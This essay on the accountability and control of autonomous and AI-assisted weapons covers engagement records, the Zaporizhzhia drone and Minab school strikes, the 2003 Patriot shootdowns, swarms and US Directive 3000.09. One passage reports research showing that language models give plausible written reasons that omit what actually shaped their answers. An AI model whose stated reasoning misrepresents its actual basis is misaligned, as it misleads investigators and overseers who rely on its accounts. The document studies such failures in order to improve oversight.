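The Pentagon has since required software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the 37-page instruction that introduced this requirement, "Accelerated Mission Software". The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. Teams must file these records with the other evidence about a program, much like a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. According to MeriTalk, a person must also review and approve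 any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

The record-keeping rule mainly concerns the tools that programmers use. If an engineer asks an AI coding assistant to rewrite the code that enforces a launcher's time limits, the team must record which assistant and version produced the new code. If the launcher later accepts an activation after the limit, investigators could look for the same fault in other programs that the assistant helped write. Such a record could also help establish how the team in the previous section's example came to change a munition's target profile at 02:00 and what data they tested the change on.

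None of this would show what the munition did at 07:30, because the record would be the same whether it hit a tank, hit a bus or never left the launcher. The closest the instruction comes to covering operations is a requirement, in Harper's account, to monitor performance benchmarks continuously while AI capabilities are in use. That would need some data from the field, but a benchmark summarises many uses, so a force could report a good monthly average without keeping the data from any one strike.

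The two kinds of record are still useful together. If the engagement record includes the exact software version, investigators can trace a strike to the file on how engineers built and tested that version.

### A model engagement record

The following record is designed for a loitering munition that can choose its own targets. The last column applies to a case in which jamming cuts the munition's link shortly after launch and the impact destroys the munition.

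| Field | What it contains | Question for the inquiry | Does a copy survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and ROE in force | The attack order, the ROE and any amendments, with the time the unit received each | Who had authority to attack, and under which rules? | Yes, at headquarters |
| Basis for the target's status | Intelligence sources, dates of imagery, the last reviewer, and which checks staff completed or skipped | Why did staff think the target was lawful? | Yes, at headquarters |
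| Approval and activation | The approving commander, the operator, the time, and the operating limits they entered | Who released the weapon, and within what limits? | Yes, in the launcher |
| Software and model version | Version numbers and a digital fingerprint of the files actually loaded | Was this the version that testers had approved? | Yes, in the launcher |
| Target profile | Object classes, the score needed for an attack, and any exclusions | What had people set the weapon to attack? | Yes, in the launcher |
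| Sensor data | Images or signals and the weapon's position, from detection to impact | What was in front of the weapon? | Only what the munition sent before the link failed |
| Confidence | The score for each candidate target, including those the weapon rejected | How doubtful was the identification, and did the software follow the profile? | Only what the munition sent before the link failed |
| Operator inputs | Every command, and every alert that appeared without a response | Did anyone try to stop the attack? | Yes, in the operator's console |
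| Link status | Signal strength, the time of any loss, and the last message each side received | Could a command to abort have reached the weapon? | The console's half |
| Time and outcome | Times of detection, dive and impact, and later observation of the damage | What did the weapon hit, and when did the force know? | Partly, if someone observed the site |

The record should include when a unit received its ROE as well as when they were issued, because the two can be hours apart. HMS *Conqueror* took about two hours to get a clean copy of the rule that allowed it to attack the *Belgrano*. The digital fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. It would expose an altered profile even if somebody had forgotten to update the version name on the operator's screen. Recording when each target was displayed and approved would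 also help settle disputes like the one over how long Israeli officers spent on each name from Lavender.

Investigators can misread a confidence score in a weapon's log. Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier on test images, half of which showed military vehicles, so that a score of 0.95 meant a 95% chance of a military vehicle, or odds of 19 to 1. The weapon then searches an area with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles. If the classifier otherwise behaves as it did in testing, the odds fall to 19 × 20/980, or about 0.39 to 1, and the same score means only a 28% chance of a military vehicle. An investigator who found "0.95" in the log might think the identification was nearly certain. To judge whether the commander acted reasonably, she would also need the test conditions and the estimated mix of military and civilian vehicles in the area.

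In the earlier case of the munition that killed a farmer driving to market, investigators could use the launcher's copy to prove the late activation, the missing time limit and the changed profile, even if the munition burned up completely. Without the sensor data, though, they could not tell whether the munition misidentified the farmer's truck as an army truck or aimed at a real army truck and missed. They could discipline people for breaching their orders but would still not know what caused the death.

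### Preserving the data from the flight

An expendable munition normally destroys its memory when it explodes. An armoured flight recorder like those on airliners would weigh more than many small drones can lift, so the practical alternative is to send data back before impact.

Suppose jamming has reduced the link to 10 kilobits per second. A 500-byte text entry with the time, position, object class and score would take 0.4 seconds to send. A 50-kilobyte image would take 40 seconds, which is too long if the final dive lasts ten seconds. The munition should therefore send the text first, then the image if there is time. With no link, a force might have to rely on a second drone to film the strike. Transmitting is also a military risk, because the enemy can locate the source of a radio signal.

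Storage is a smaller problem for a single camera. Compressed video of a two-hour flight, at five megabits per second, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Uncompressed high-definition colour video of the same flight, at 30 frames per second, would take up about 1.3 terabytes. Compression can discard details that affected the classifier's score, so a sensible compromise would be to compress most of the video and keep the original frames for about a second around each detection.

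If a munition fails to explode, the enemy may recover its log and learn where the munition came from, what it was searching for and how to hide from it. Encryption can protect the log fairly well, because the munition carries only the key that encrypts the data, and the key that decrypts it stays at headquarters. The target-recognition model is harder to protect, because the munition's own processor must read it during flight.

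An inquiry also needs to know that nobody altered the records afterwards. One method is to compute a fingerprint for each entry from both that entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Here *H* is the function that produces the fingerprint. If someone edits entry 12, its fingerprint and all later ones stop matching the copies held by another office. This check detects later edits, but not an entry that was false from the start, such as an activation made under a colleague's login.

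### What wreckage revealed in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, killing three people. In August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officials and experts believed an AI system, with no human pilot, had guided the drone that killed them. The officials and experts had no Russian records and inferred this from wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* summarise the evidence.

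| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of a group of about six was sending radio signals. | Nobody was steering them by radio. | They might have followed a programmed route. |
| Their Nvidia minicomputers contained images of the terrain. | A drone could compare these with its camera's view to stay on course. | Navigation does not involve choosing a target. |
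| According to Ukrainian experts, the code showed which objects the software had learned to recognise, including propane tanks. | The drones could probably select an object by themselves. | The drone may not have used this function on the fatal flight. |
| The drone descended toward the station, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded. | It was probably attacking something at the station. | Nobody can tell from this which object it was aiming at. |

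The code is the most important evidence, because a drone on a fixed route would not need software that recognises propane tanks. As Rzeczpospolita points out, the missing antenna would not prove autonomy by itself, since a drone on a fixed route does not need one. Together with the radio silence, the code makes it likely that the drones could choose an object on arrival.

The evidence about the fatal drone is weaker. Officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. The summaries also differ on where the two intact drones came from. Meduza seems to place them in the July attack and Rzeczpospolita in earlier ones, when the software might have been different. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if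 the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI guidance. Semafor's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), omits that condition.

"Fully autonomous" may also be the wrong label. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone toward a specific location, which the other accounts identify as the petrol station. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone could count as semi-autonomous if it only chose between propane tanks at a station its operator had selected, but it would be autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it found on the way. Experts with access to the code might be able to tell which, for example by checking whether the recognition software worked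 only near the programmed destination.

In either case, a person apparently chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. That person would have to answer for whether the station was a lawful target, but wreckage is unlikely to identify them. Of the items in the model record, the Ukrainians recovered only something like the target profile and part of the software. The order, the approval, the operator and the drone's last detections remain unknown outside Russia, and may be unknown inside it too if nobody kept records.

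### Why did the software choose that object?

Suppose the Ukrainians had also recovered the drone's final images. The most reliable next step would be to replay them through the same version of the software and check that it selected the same object. Analysts could then cover parts of an image and see how the score changed. If covering a round white tank made the score drop sharply, the software had probably responded to the tank. These tests need the original sensor data and the exact model, and a borderline result might still change on different hardware.

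Many explanation tools produce a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the software's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these tools by replacing a network's learned settings with random ones. The maps should have changed completely, because randomizing the settings erased what the network had learned, but some looked much the same. Those tools had largely been tracing the edges in the picture. An investigator who saw a neatly outlined tank on such a map could wrongly conclude that she knew why the software had chosen it.

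A language model's written reasoning can similarly be plausible but omit something that influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models began to favour "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the pattern.

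Similar text may already be entering American targeting files. Palantir's Maven Smart System is decision-support software that combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence for military planners. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes a more modest role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. If the first description is right, a file could contain a fluent legal argument that doesn't record why the target was proposed or what the commander was thinking.

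People also misstate their reasons for acting, and an officer's explanation after a bad strike may be no more accurate than a heat map. But investigators can question the officer and compare her answers with the orders and images she had at the time. They should likewise treat a machine-generated explanation as a claim to test against the stored data. A force that cannot store everything should therefore give the inputs and the model version priority over generated explanations.

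### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 168, and most of the dead were children. According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), Reuters reported within a week that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible.

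The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which normally flies to a target that people have chosen. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the missile almost certainly struck the coordinates it was given. If he is right, a log of the launch and flight could be complete and show no fault. The mistake was in the targeting file's information about what stood at those coordinates, so the model record needs a field for the basis of the target's status.

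The school had once been inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 a wall separated them, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Inquirer (2026), found that the separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that Google Earth images showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, states that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 using a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the entry.

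The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall, the entrances and perhaps the play area. The age of the images would then be only part of the explanation, because someone could still have noticed the school in them. The file may have kept a classification that was older than its images, or reviewers may have checked that the buildings still stood but not what they were used for. Releasing the file's dates and notes would probably settle this.

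### Did AI have any part in the Minab strike?

No public evidence shows that AI picked the school. Albergotti reported in Semafor that the people who gathered intelligence and compiled target lists were to blame, citing former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources said the compound was probably on a list that US Central Command had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But much of this describes how the process normally works, and Albergotti does not appear to have seen the Minab file.

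Later reporting by Bloomberg does suggest that AI played a part. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

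These accounts are compatible. People could have put the site on the list years earlier, and staff in 2026 could have skipped a careful check because they thought Maven was doing one. Researchers call this kind of automation bias an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system gave no warning. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir afterwards built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven did not do this adequately in February. This also weakens Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An AI system might well have found the school by searching the internet for the site, but only if someone had set it up to do so.

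The evidence on the Minab school strike best supports the conclusion that human-compiled intelligence was wrong and that overreliance on an AI-enabled system probably helped the error go uncorrected. The claim about overreliance rests on anonymous officials and mainly on one news organisation's investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school.

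Three entries in an engagement record could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty:

- Who or what nominated the coordinates, and when.
- Which checks staff carried out. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone used an optional procedure, called target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target.
- What Maven displayed about the site, including any warning, and who saw it.

The military may already have all three. A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but more than 120 days later it had released no findings. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, the main inquiry had been nearly complete for months, officials said in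 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

Outsiders have still been able to judge some of the state's conduct. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Minab strike and one other. But neither could establish from satellite images and press reports which officer knew what, as a case against an individual would require.

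A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. In October, it said the investigation was still going on.

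## Limits, interruption and shutdown

Engagement records can help explain a wrongful attack, but preventing one requires weapons that a force can govern. The force must be able to set limits before launch on what a weapon can do, and to stop it after launch. The Pentagon's governability principle mainly concerns stopping the weapon, but limits deserve at least as much attention because they still apply when no command can reach it.

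### Limits set before launch

A commander can limit where and for how long a weapon operates, the types of target it may attack and the number of attacks it may make. The American anti-submarine mine CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, shows how effective such limits can be. It was anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, rates its risk of unintended engagement as extremely low in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). There were no civilian objects at that depth, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. How long the mine waited hardly mattered because its area and target type were so tightly limited.

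Limits are harder to set when the target moves. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew toward a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its old position, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large and may also contain neutral ships.

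The Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small munition, to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator check on it, but would also have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

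Each limit can also fail in its own way. An area limit works only if the weapon's position reading is correct, and false satellite-navigation signals can shift the whole search area without causing any visible fault. The commander's information can go out of date before a time limit expires. A target-type limit lets through anything that resembles the target, including decoys and some civilian vehicles. A cap on engagements limits the number of attacks but does not prevent wrong ones within that number.

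### How exposure grows with area and time

In an invented example, a system watches 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes. Three civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre per hour, and the system wrongly engages 2% of them. The number of wrongful engagements to expect is

expected wrongful engagements = *r* × *A* × *t* × *q*

where *r* is the number of civilian entries per square kilometre per hour, *A* the area, *t* the time in hours and *q* the error rate. Over 20 minutes there are 3 × 4 × ⅓ = 4 entries and 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 expected wrongful engagements. If the errors are independent, the formula from the supply-truck example, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* for *n* entries, gives the chance of at least one.

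| Area | Time | Civilian entries | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 20 minutes | 4 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 4 km² | 2 hours | 24 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 16 km² | 20 minutes | 16 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 16 km² | 2 hours | 96 | 1.92 | 86% |

The weapon is equally accurate in every row. Doubling each side of the search area quadruples the exposure, though the change may look modest on a map. The calculation assumes that the area starts with no civilian vehicles and that the system assesses each vehicle once on entry. A car that repeatedly crosses the boundary would count several times.

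A longer search may also find more enemy targets, so a commander shouldn't simply choose the lowest limits. But the number of targets found often grows more slowly than civilian exposure. If the targets are howitzers already hidden in the area, the system will probably find most of them early, while civilian traffic continues at the same rate into the second hour.

### What a cap adds

If the commander in the two-hour case limits the system to two engagements and the errors are independent, the expected number of wrongful engagements falls only from 0.48 to 0.47. Without the limit, the chance of three or more was already only about 1%.

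But errors often have a common cause. A software fault, a coat of snow or a new model of farm trailer can make a classifier misidentify one vehicle after another. If a system attacks every civilian vehicle it detects on one random day in 50 and makes no mistakes on the other days, its average error rate is still 2%.

| Two-hour search with 24 civilian entries | Independent errors | Shared fault on one day in 50 |
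|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful engagements, no cap | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Chance of at least one | 38% | 2% |
| Number of wrongful engagements on a bad day | Usually 1 or 2 | 24 |
| Expected wrongful engagements, cap of two | 0.47 | 0.04 |

The cap therefore mainly protects against shared faults, and an average error rate does not show its value. Testing may also miss such a fault. Testers who tried this system on 50 separate days would have about a 36% chance of never seeing the fault, and might conclude that the system made no mistakes.

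A cap also has to cover the whole operation. If a brigade launches 100 munitions that run the same software, and each may attack once, one software fault can still cause 100 wrongful attacks.

### Stopping a weapon after launch

An operator veto can work in two ways. The weapon can propose a target and wait for consent, or it can attack unless the operator objects in time. Both designs let the operator refuse, but if the link fails or the operator looks away, only the second will attack.

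An abort command ends an attack under way, so it has to arrive in time. If the operator takes two seconds to react, the link adds one second and the munition needs two more to pull up, an abort takes five seconds. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in that time, so an abort comes too late if the need for it arises any closer to the target. The force also has to authenticate the command, because an enemy who could imitate it could call off every attack. After a successful abort, the munition is still armed and in the air, and it has to come down somewhere.

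Automatic self-deactivation needs no communications link. A timer or a boundary check is simple to build, and engineers can put it in a separate circuit so that a fault in the targeting software does not disable it. Making a weapon switch itself off when it is making a mistake is much harder. A classifier that confidently mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle produces the same output as one that has found an armoured vehicle. Designers can use indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between two sensors. If intelligence reported five howitzers and the weapon finds 30, it should probably stop. These checks will catch some errors, but no one knows how to build a weapon that does everything implied by the Pentagon's phrase "detect and avoid unintended consequences".

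### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive's main rule on time and area covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

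This rule sets no maximum area or time. If the commander intends a search of 100 square kilometres for six hours, a weapon that stays within those limits complies. The rule also does not require a weapon to stop just because it has lost its communications link, so a jammed munition may continue while it remains within its limits. Once it can no longer finish within them, it must stop, because it has no link for requesting more human input.

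The 2023 directive has no separate rule on lost communications. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only as possible causes of failure. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but under the directive this does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets".

The 2012 edition was more specific about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It prohibited them, if communications degraded or failed, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. Work's CNAS paper quotes the core of that prohibition.

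| Requirement in the 2023 directive | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Other autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engage only targets an operator has selected | Yes, by definition | No | No |
| Let an operator intervene before unacceptable damage occurs | No general rule | Yes, by definition | No general rule |
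| Follow a special rule when communications fail | None | None | None |

The directive's definitions partly replace the missing rule, because a weapon's category can depend on what it does after losing contact with its operator. A drone that normally attacks only targets its pilot has picked, but is designed to choose its own when jammed, has an autonomous mode. It is therefore not purely semi-autonomous and may need the senior approval that the directive reserves for autonomous weapons.

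The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene even after a failure, including one caused by jamming. A Phalanx gun can meet this requirement because its crew is on the same ship. A drone whose only off switch depends on a radio link seems not to meet it, at least where the enemy can jam that link.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American ground-based air and missile defence system, shows how little a human decision may add even when a crew is present and the controls work. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 CNAS paper by John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer has described the system as automated with a human override. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq,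 Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people.

One was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no answer and launched a missile. Both airmen died instantly.

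Identification had failed for several reasons. The Tornado's transponder probably had a power fault that gave its crew no warning. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted ones that all coalition aircraft used. Its computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to describe this isolation, not a decision by the computer to fire.

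US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it said the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures and ROE. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the ROE, but it listed those rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from attacking a misclassified friendly aircraft. The board's explanation is better because the rules allowed the crew to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew largely relied on the computer to identify one. In practice, the ROE did not provide the check on the computer's judgement that they should have.

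The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to its carrier on 2 April. A Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and notified an air-defence coordination centre, which then made the same mistake, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries reported an incoming missile before the centre ordered one of them to launch status. If both batteries applied similar criteria to the same jet, the second report did little to confirm the first, just as two classifiers with a shared fault are no safer than one.

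A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and the two shootdowns would mean less than one error per million chances. Yet of the 11 engagements in these figures, nine against missiles and two against aircraft, 18% were against friends. As in the earlier example of a classifier searching for rare military vehicles, a very low error rate still led to a large share of wrong attacks.

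The automation also had successes. The task force judged that Patriot had certainly or probably stopped all nine missiles, and none of them killed anyone. The task force still recommended more operator involvement and control, better identification equipment and a better shared picture of the airspace.

*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on procurement, arguing that a disconnect between Army users and software contractors caused the malfunction and that better Army organisation could not have prevented it. This may be right about the software, but it is less convincing about the Tornado deaths. The British board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the operators had waited to fire, so a different firing doctrine could have saved it without software changes.

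Such mistakes still happen with newer equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one, though nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

### When a veto is real

The Patriot crew had a veto in the ordinary sense, since the battery did not fire at the Tornado until they launched, but they lacked a good reason to use it. Their screen showed a missile, the identification query had gone unanswered, and they had no view of the wider airspace that might have contradicted either sign of a threat.

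An operator needs time, an independent source of evidence, and the knowledge that refusing is acceptable. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on spotting false alarms. A crew trained this way would need unusual confidence to override the computer.

Workload can also make a veto ineffective. Suppose an operator has 20 seconds to object before each munition dives and needs 15 seconds to review the video properly. The operator can review one alert in time, but if three arrive together, two munitions will dive without a proper review unless they are designed to wait for consent.

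A force can test before a war whether operators will use their veto. Instructors could include friendly aircraft or civilian vehicles in an exercise, mark them as hostile on the screen, and count how many the operators refuse to attack. If operators approve attacks on nearly all of them, the force should not rely on the veto in its risk estimates.

However, if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that held fire for more evidence might have died. This danger limits what any veto can do in self-defence and makes the earlier bounds more important. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq had, might have kept the Tornado from appearing as a threat, without requiring anyone to make a better decision in one minute.

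### Swarms

Individual vetoes become impractical when many munitions attack at once. Work gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each able to find and strike its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Human vetoes over each strike would require 40 operators to watch them. Work concludes that the human decision to attack the group of vehicles is enough. That is reasonable when someone has just confirmed that the group is there and is military.

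Drones in a swarm exchange information and coordinate after launch, which Work expects will help attackers overwhelm defences with fewer weapons. Sharing information could also reduce mistakes if a second drone looks at a doubtful target from another angle. But if the swarm acts on one drone's detection without checking it, a single misidentification can lead to an attack by many drones.

Stopping a swarm is harder than stopping one weapon. Suppose an abort command has an independent 99% chance of reaching each of 50 drones. The chance that it reaches all of them is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves roughly a 39% chance that at least one continues. Drones can relay the command to each other, but jamming may split the swarm into groups that cannot communicate. It would be safer to give each drone permission to attack that expires unless renewed, because a drone that loses contact would then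 stop attacking.

The ICRC's more basic objection is that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which arises from the drones' interaction and which nobody programmed into any one of them. Users could predict such swarms only in terms of probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. Artillery shells also scatter, so probability alone does not seem a sufficient objection. But testers can measure a gun's scatter on a range, and it stays much the same from day to day. A swarm's behaviour may depend on how many drones survive and which can still communicate, and nobody can test every combination. A commander can deal with part of this uncertainty by setting outer limits that hold however the drones coordinate, such as a hard boundary and a cap on total attacks, divided among the drones before launch.

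### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems stop learning before release, but a continual-learning system keeps adjusting itself with new data after a force has fielded it. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification loses much of its value for such a weapon because the tests covered an earlier version of its behaviour. An enemy could also feed the weapon misleading data through camouflage or electronic deception. Areej does not claim that anyone has used such a weapon, and the drone attacks she cites from Ukraine did not involve learning in combat.

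The timing of the learning matters a lot. If a weapon changes how it selects targets during an attack, it no longer follows the rule the commander approved, and the error rate in the exposure formula may rise while the weapon is in the air. The ICRC thinks weapons that learn during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This is persuasive for learning that affects what the weapon attacks, but a little too broad in general, since a weapon might learn only how to fly in gusty wind.

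If engineers instead collect data from each mission and install an updated model overnight, they can test it first. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%, they need to run it on about 150 civilian vehicles without a false alarm, compared with 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. A test that small could be repeated every night with stored images. The Department of Defense's directive favours automated testing where feasible and requires tests of later changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. It also calls for AI that engineers can reprogram rapidly, so there will be steady pressure to shorten the tests.

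The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in an earlier approval. A commander's permission for a particular operation should probably end more readily, because a commander can renew it in minutes while a senior review may take months. Even a small change to the software that selects targets should end the permission, and it should not be renewed until someone has accepted the test results. The permission should also end if a new enemy decoy appears, refugees move into the area or there is an unexplained wrongful attack. A correction to the battery display need not end it. A force that keeps the previous version of the software can use it while testers examine the new one, unless the change was made to fix a dangerous fault.

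### The weapon that stops when jammed

Military critics object that a weapon that shuts down when it loses its link is useless where armies need it most. Jamming is heaviest near the front and around valuable targets such as air defences, so an enemy with a cheap transmitter can defeat an expensive attack. This is one reason armies are attracted to drones that need no link, like those a Ukrainian developer says his country tested near Bakhmut.

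Work makes a related argument about supervision in general. He thinks that if policy required people to be able to deactivate every weapon at all times, commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons and harm more civilians. They might, but they could also choose a guided weapon aimed at a specific target, or not attack.

The best reply is that a weapon can be governable without a link. Accepting the objection in full means giving up only the abort command and the veto. The limits on area, time, target type and number of attacks operate inside the weapon and still apply when the radio is jammed. A weapon that loses contact could therefore continue under tighter limits, so that the enemy could shorten the attack by jamming but could not cancel it. In the invented example, a commander might allow two hours of searching while an operator is watching but only 20 minutes after the link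 fails. The expected number of wrongful engagements in the unsupervised period would then be 0.08 instead of as much as 0.48.

The Patriot case is a reason to tighten the limits when a weapon loses contact, rather than just keep them. The British inquiry thought that a battery with better communications would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Losing contact can therefore make mistakes more likely and also remove the means of correcting them. A rule that gave a jammed weapon more freedom, such as by letting it choose new targets because its pilot no longer can, would increase the risk when nobody can intervene.

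Even so, some military value would be lost in two situations. An enemy who learned of the 20-minute rule could start jamming early and keep vehicles hidden until the time ran out. The same electronic attack might also disrupt satellite navigation. The weapon could not then reliably locate its boundary, and should stop unless it had another way to determine its position.

How much loss of contact is acceptable depends on where the weapon is used. Against warships on the open sea or tanks in empty desert, there may be little reason to make a jammed weapon stop before its limits expire. In a town, even 20 minutes without contact could expose hundreds of people to a weapon that nobody can call off, so a force that cannot keep a link there should use something else.

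## What United States doctrine requires and leaves out

The main public American documents set no limit on how long a jammed weapon may keep searching a town. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, leaves such limits to the commander's intentions and to rules of engagement. The Standing Rules of Engagement apply to American forces abroad, and commanders adapt them to each operation, but their public part has no provision on autonomous weapons. In 2026 the administration told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, limited which uses suppliers may forbid, and ordered a new version of the directive. No text published by early December supplies the missing rules.

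### Where the directive relies on rules of engagement

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to follow the "applicable" ROE. The armed services must also train operators to use the weapon under applicable or reasonably expected ROE, and senior officials check this before fielding. But the directive does not identify any ROE or require anyone to write rules for a new weapon before a force uses it.

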